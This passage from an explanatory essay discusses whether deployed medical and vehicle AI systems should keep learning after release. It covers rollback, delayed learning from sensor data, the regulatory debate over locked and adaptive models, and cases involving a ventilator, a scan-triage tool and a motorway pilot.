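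Automatic rollback restores an earlier version when performance falls below a limit, but it cannot undo actions already taken, such as delivering a dose of insulin. Saving the versions takes little storage. A nightly copy of a network with 31 million 32-bit weights takes about 124 megabytes, or 45 gigabytes a year. Detecting the fall is harder and can take weeks or months if the true outcomes arrive slowly. The system must also discard the data that caused the fall, or it may learn the same mistake again the next day.

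Protection against bad data has similar limits. Software can easily reject a glucose reading of 2,000 mg/dL, but a false reading of 250 looks like an ordinary high value. The simplest defence is to wait before learning from new readings. A pump could respond to today's readings at once but learn from them only after a finger-prick test or a new sensor confirms that they were plausible. This delays adaptation by a few days, which matters little for a setting that normally changes over weeks.

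### The dispute over locked models

In *Algorithms on Regulatory Lockdown in Medicine* (*Science*, 2019), Babic, Gerke and colleagues asked whether a regulator should authorise only the version it has reviewed or permit an algorithm that adapts. They think the distinction between locked and adaptive systems misses the main risks, because a locked model can become dangerous when patients or practice change. They therefore want regulators to monitor both kinds continuously. This differs from the case for learning in service that people sometimes cite the paper as making. They also worry about "subtle, often unrecognized parametric updates", according to a press text that Technology Networks republished as *Keeping Algorithms on Lockdown*.

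The drift studies support them on the first point, because several models lost accuracy even though nobody had changed them. But whether a model is locked still affects what a regulator can do with the monitoring. If a locked model fails in 50 hospitals, the maker can examine one version, and one repair may fix the fault in all of them. If each hospital's model has learned separately, investigators first have to establish which version each hospital was running and whether the others share the fault.

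*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) argues against online updates because they create a "moving target" for version control and for finding the cause of a failure. It recommends statistical tests that compare new data with old and raise an alarm when the two differ. The objection is strong against a system that keeps no history but weaker against the Omnipod, which changes its basal rate at known times by a known rule. An investigator with the dose records could therefore, in principle, recalculate every value.

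Supporters of more learning after deployment argue that rules written for slowly changing devices keep patients on outdated models. *Algorithm Change Protocols in the Regulation of Adaptive Machine Learning–Based Medical Devices* (Gilbert, Fenech and colleagues, 2021) links realising the full benefits of medical AI in the EU to change protocols, an early name for the plans that US law now allows. This is a case for making updates easier, which can be done without letting a device approve its own.

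The records Wu and colleagues collected suggest that regulation only partly explains the lack of retraining. Makers went back to the FDA for new functions and wider claims, typically within about 17 months, but seldom reported retraining. Wu and colleagues infer that makers have a stronger financial reason to add features than to improve the original model. New data, expert labels and computing also cost money. Looser rules would remove only the regulatory obstacle, so they might lead to less retraining than their supporters hope.

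### A ventilator, a triage tool and a motorway pilot

A ventilator can measure within a single breath how much air a given pressure delivers, so it can learn how stiff a patient's lungs are and adjust the pressure as they change. This is a good case for learning, because a fixed setting would serve the patient worse. But lung injury may appear only days later, so the ventilator should not learn for itself what pressure is safe. If a tube leaks, a learning controller may also treat the lost air as a sign of stiffer lungs and raise the pressure. A fixed maximum pressure and a leak alarm protect against this, and the controller should stop learning while the alarm is on. Abstaining, which Feng's method relies on, is an option only if someone at the bedside can take over.

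The case for learning in service is weaker for a triage tool that moves urgent scans to the front of the queue, even though its mistakes usually do less immediate harm. The tool doesn't need to adapt overnight, and because radiologists eventually read every scan, the hospital can collect correct answers and run a new version in shadow mode for weeks. Monthly retraining worked almost as well as weekly for the children's admission model, and the same may well be true of a triage tool. Permanently fixed weights would be just as hard to justify as learning in service, since scanners and patients change. Offline retraining and local recalibration give the hospital most of the benefit of learning while letting someone check each version.

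The perception model in a motorway pilot should stay fixed between releases, because it gets no signal when it misses something. If each car changed its own weights, a company that found one dangerous car would also have to test every other car separately.

The car could still learn a few physical quantities, such as its weight or the grip of its tyres, because its sensors can measure how it responds to the controls. But overestimating grip is dangerous. The car in the earlier braking example needs 44 m to stop from 20 m/s. If it wrongly learned that it could brake at 7 m/s² instead of 5, it would calculate a stopping distance of about 33 m and start braking 11 m too late. Engineers could therefore let the car lower its estimate of grip immediately, but never raise it above the value they tested.
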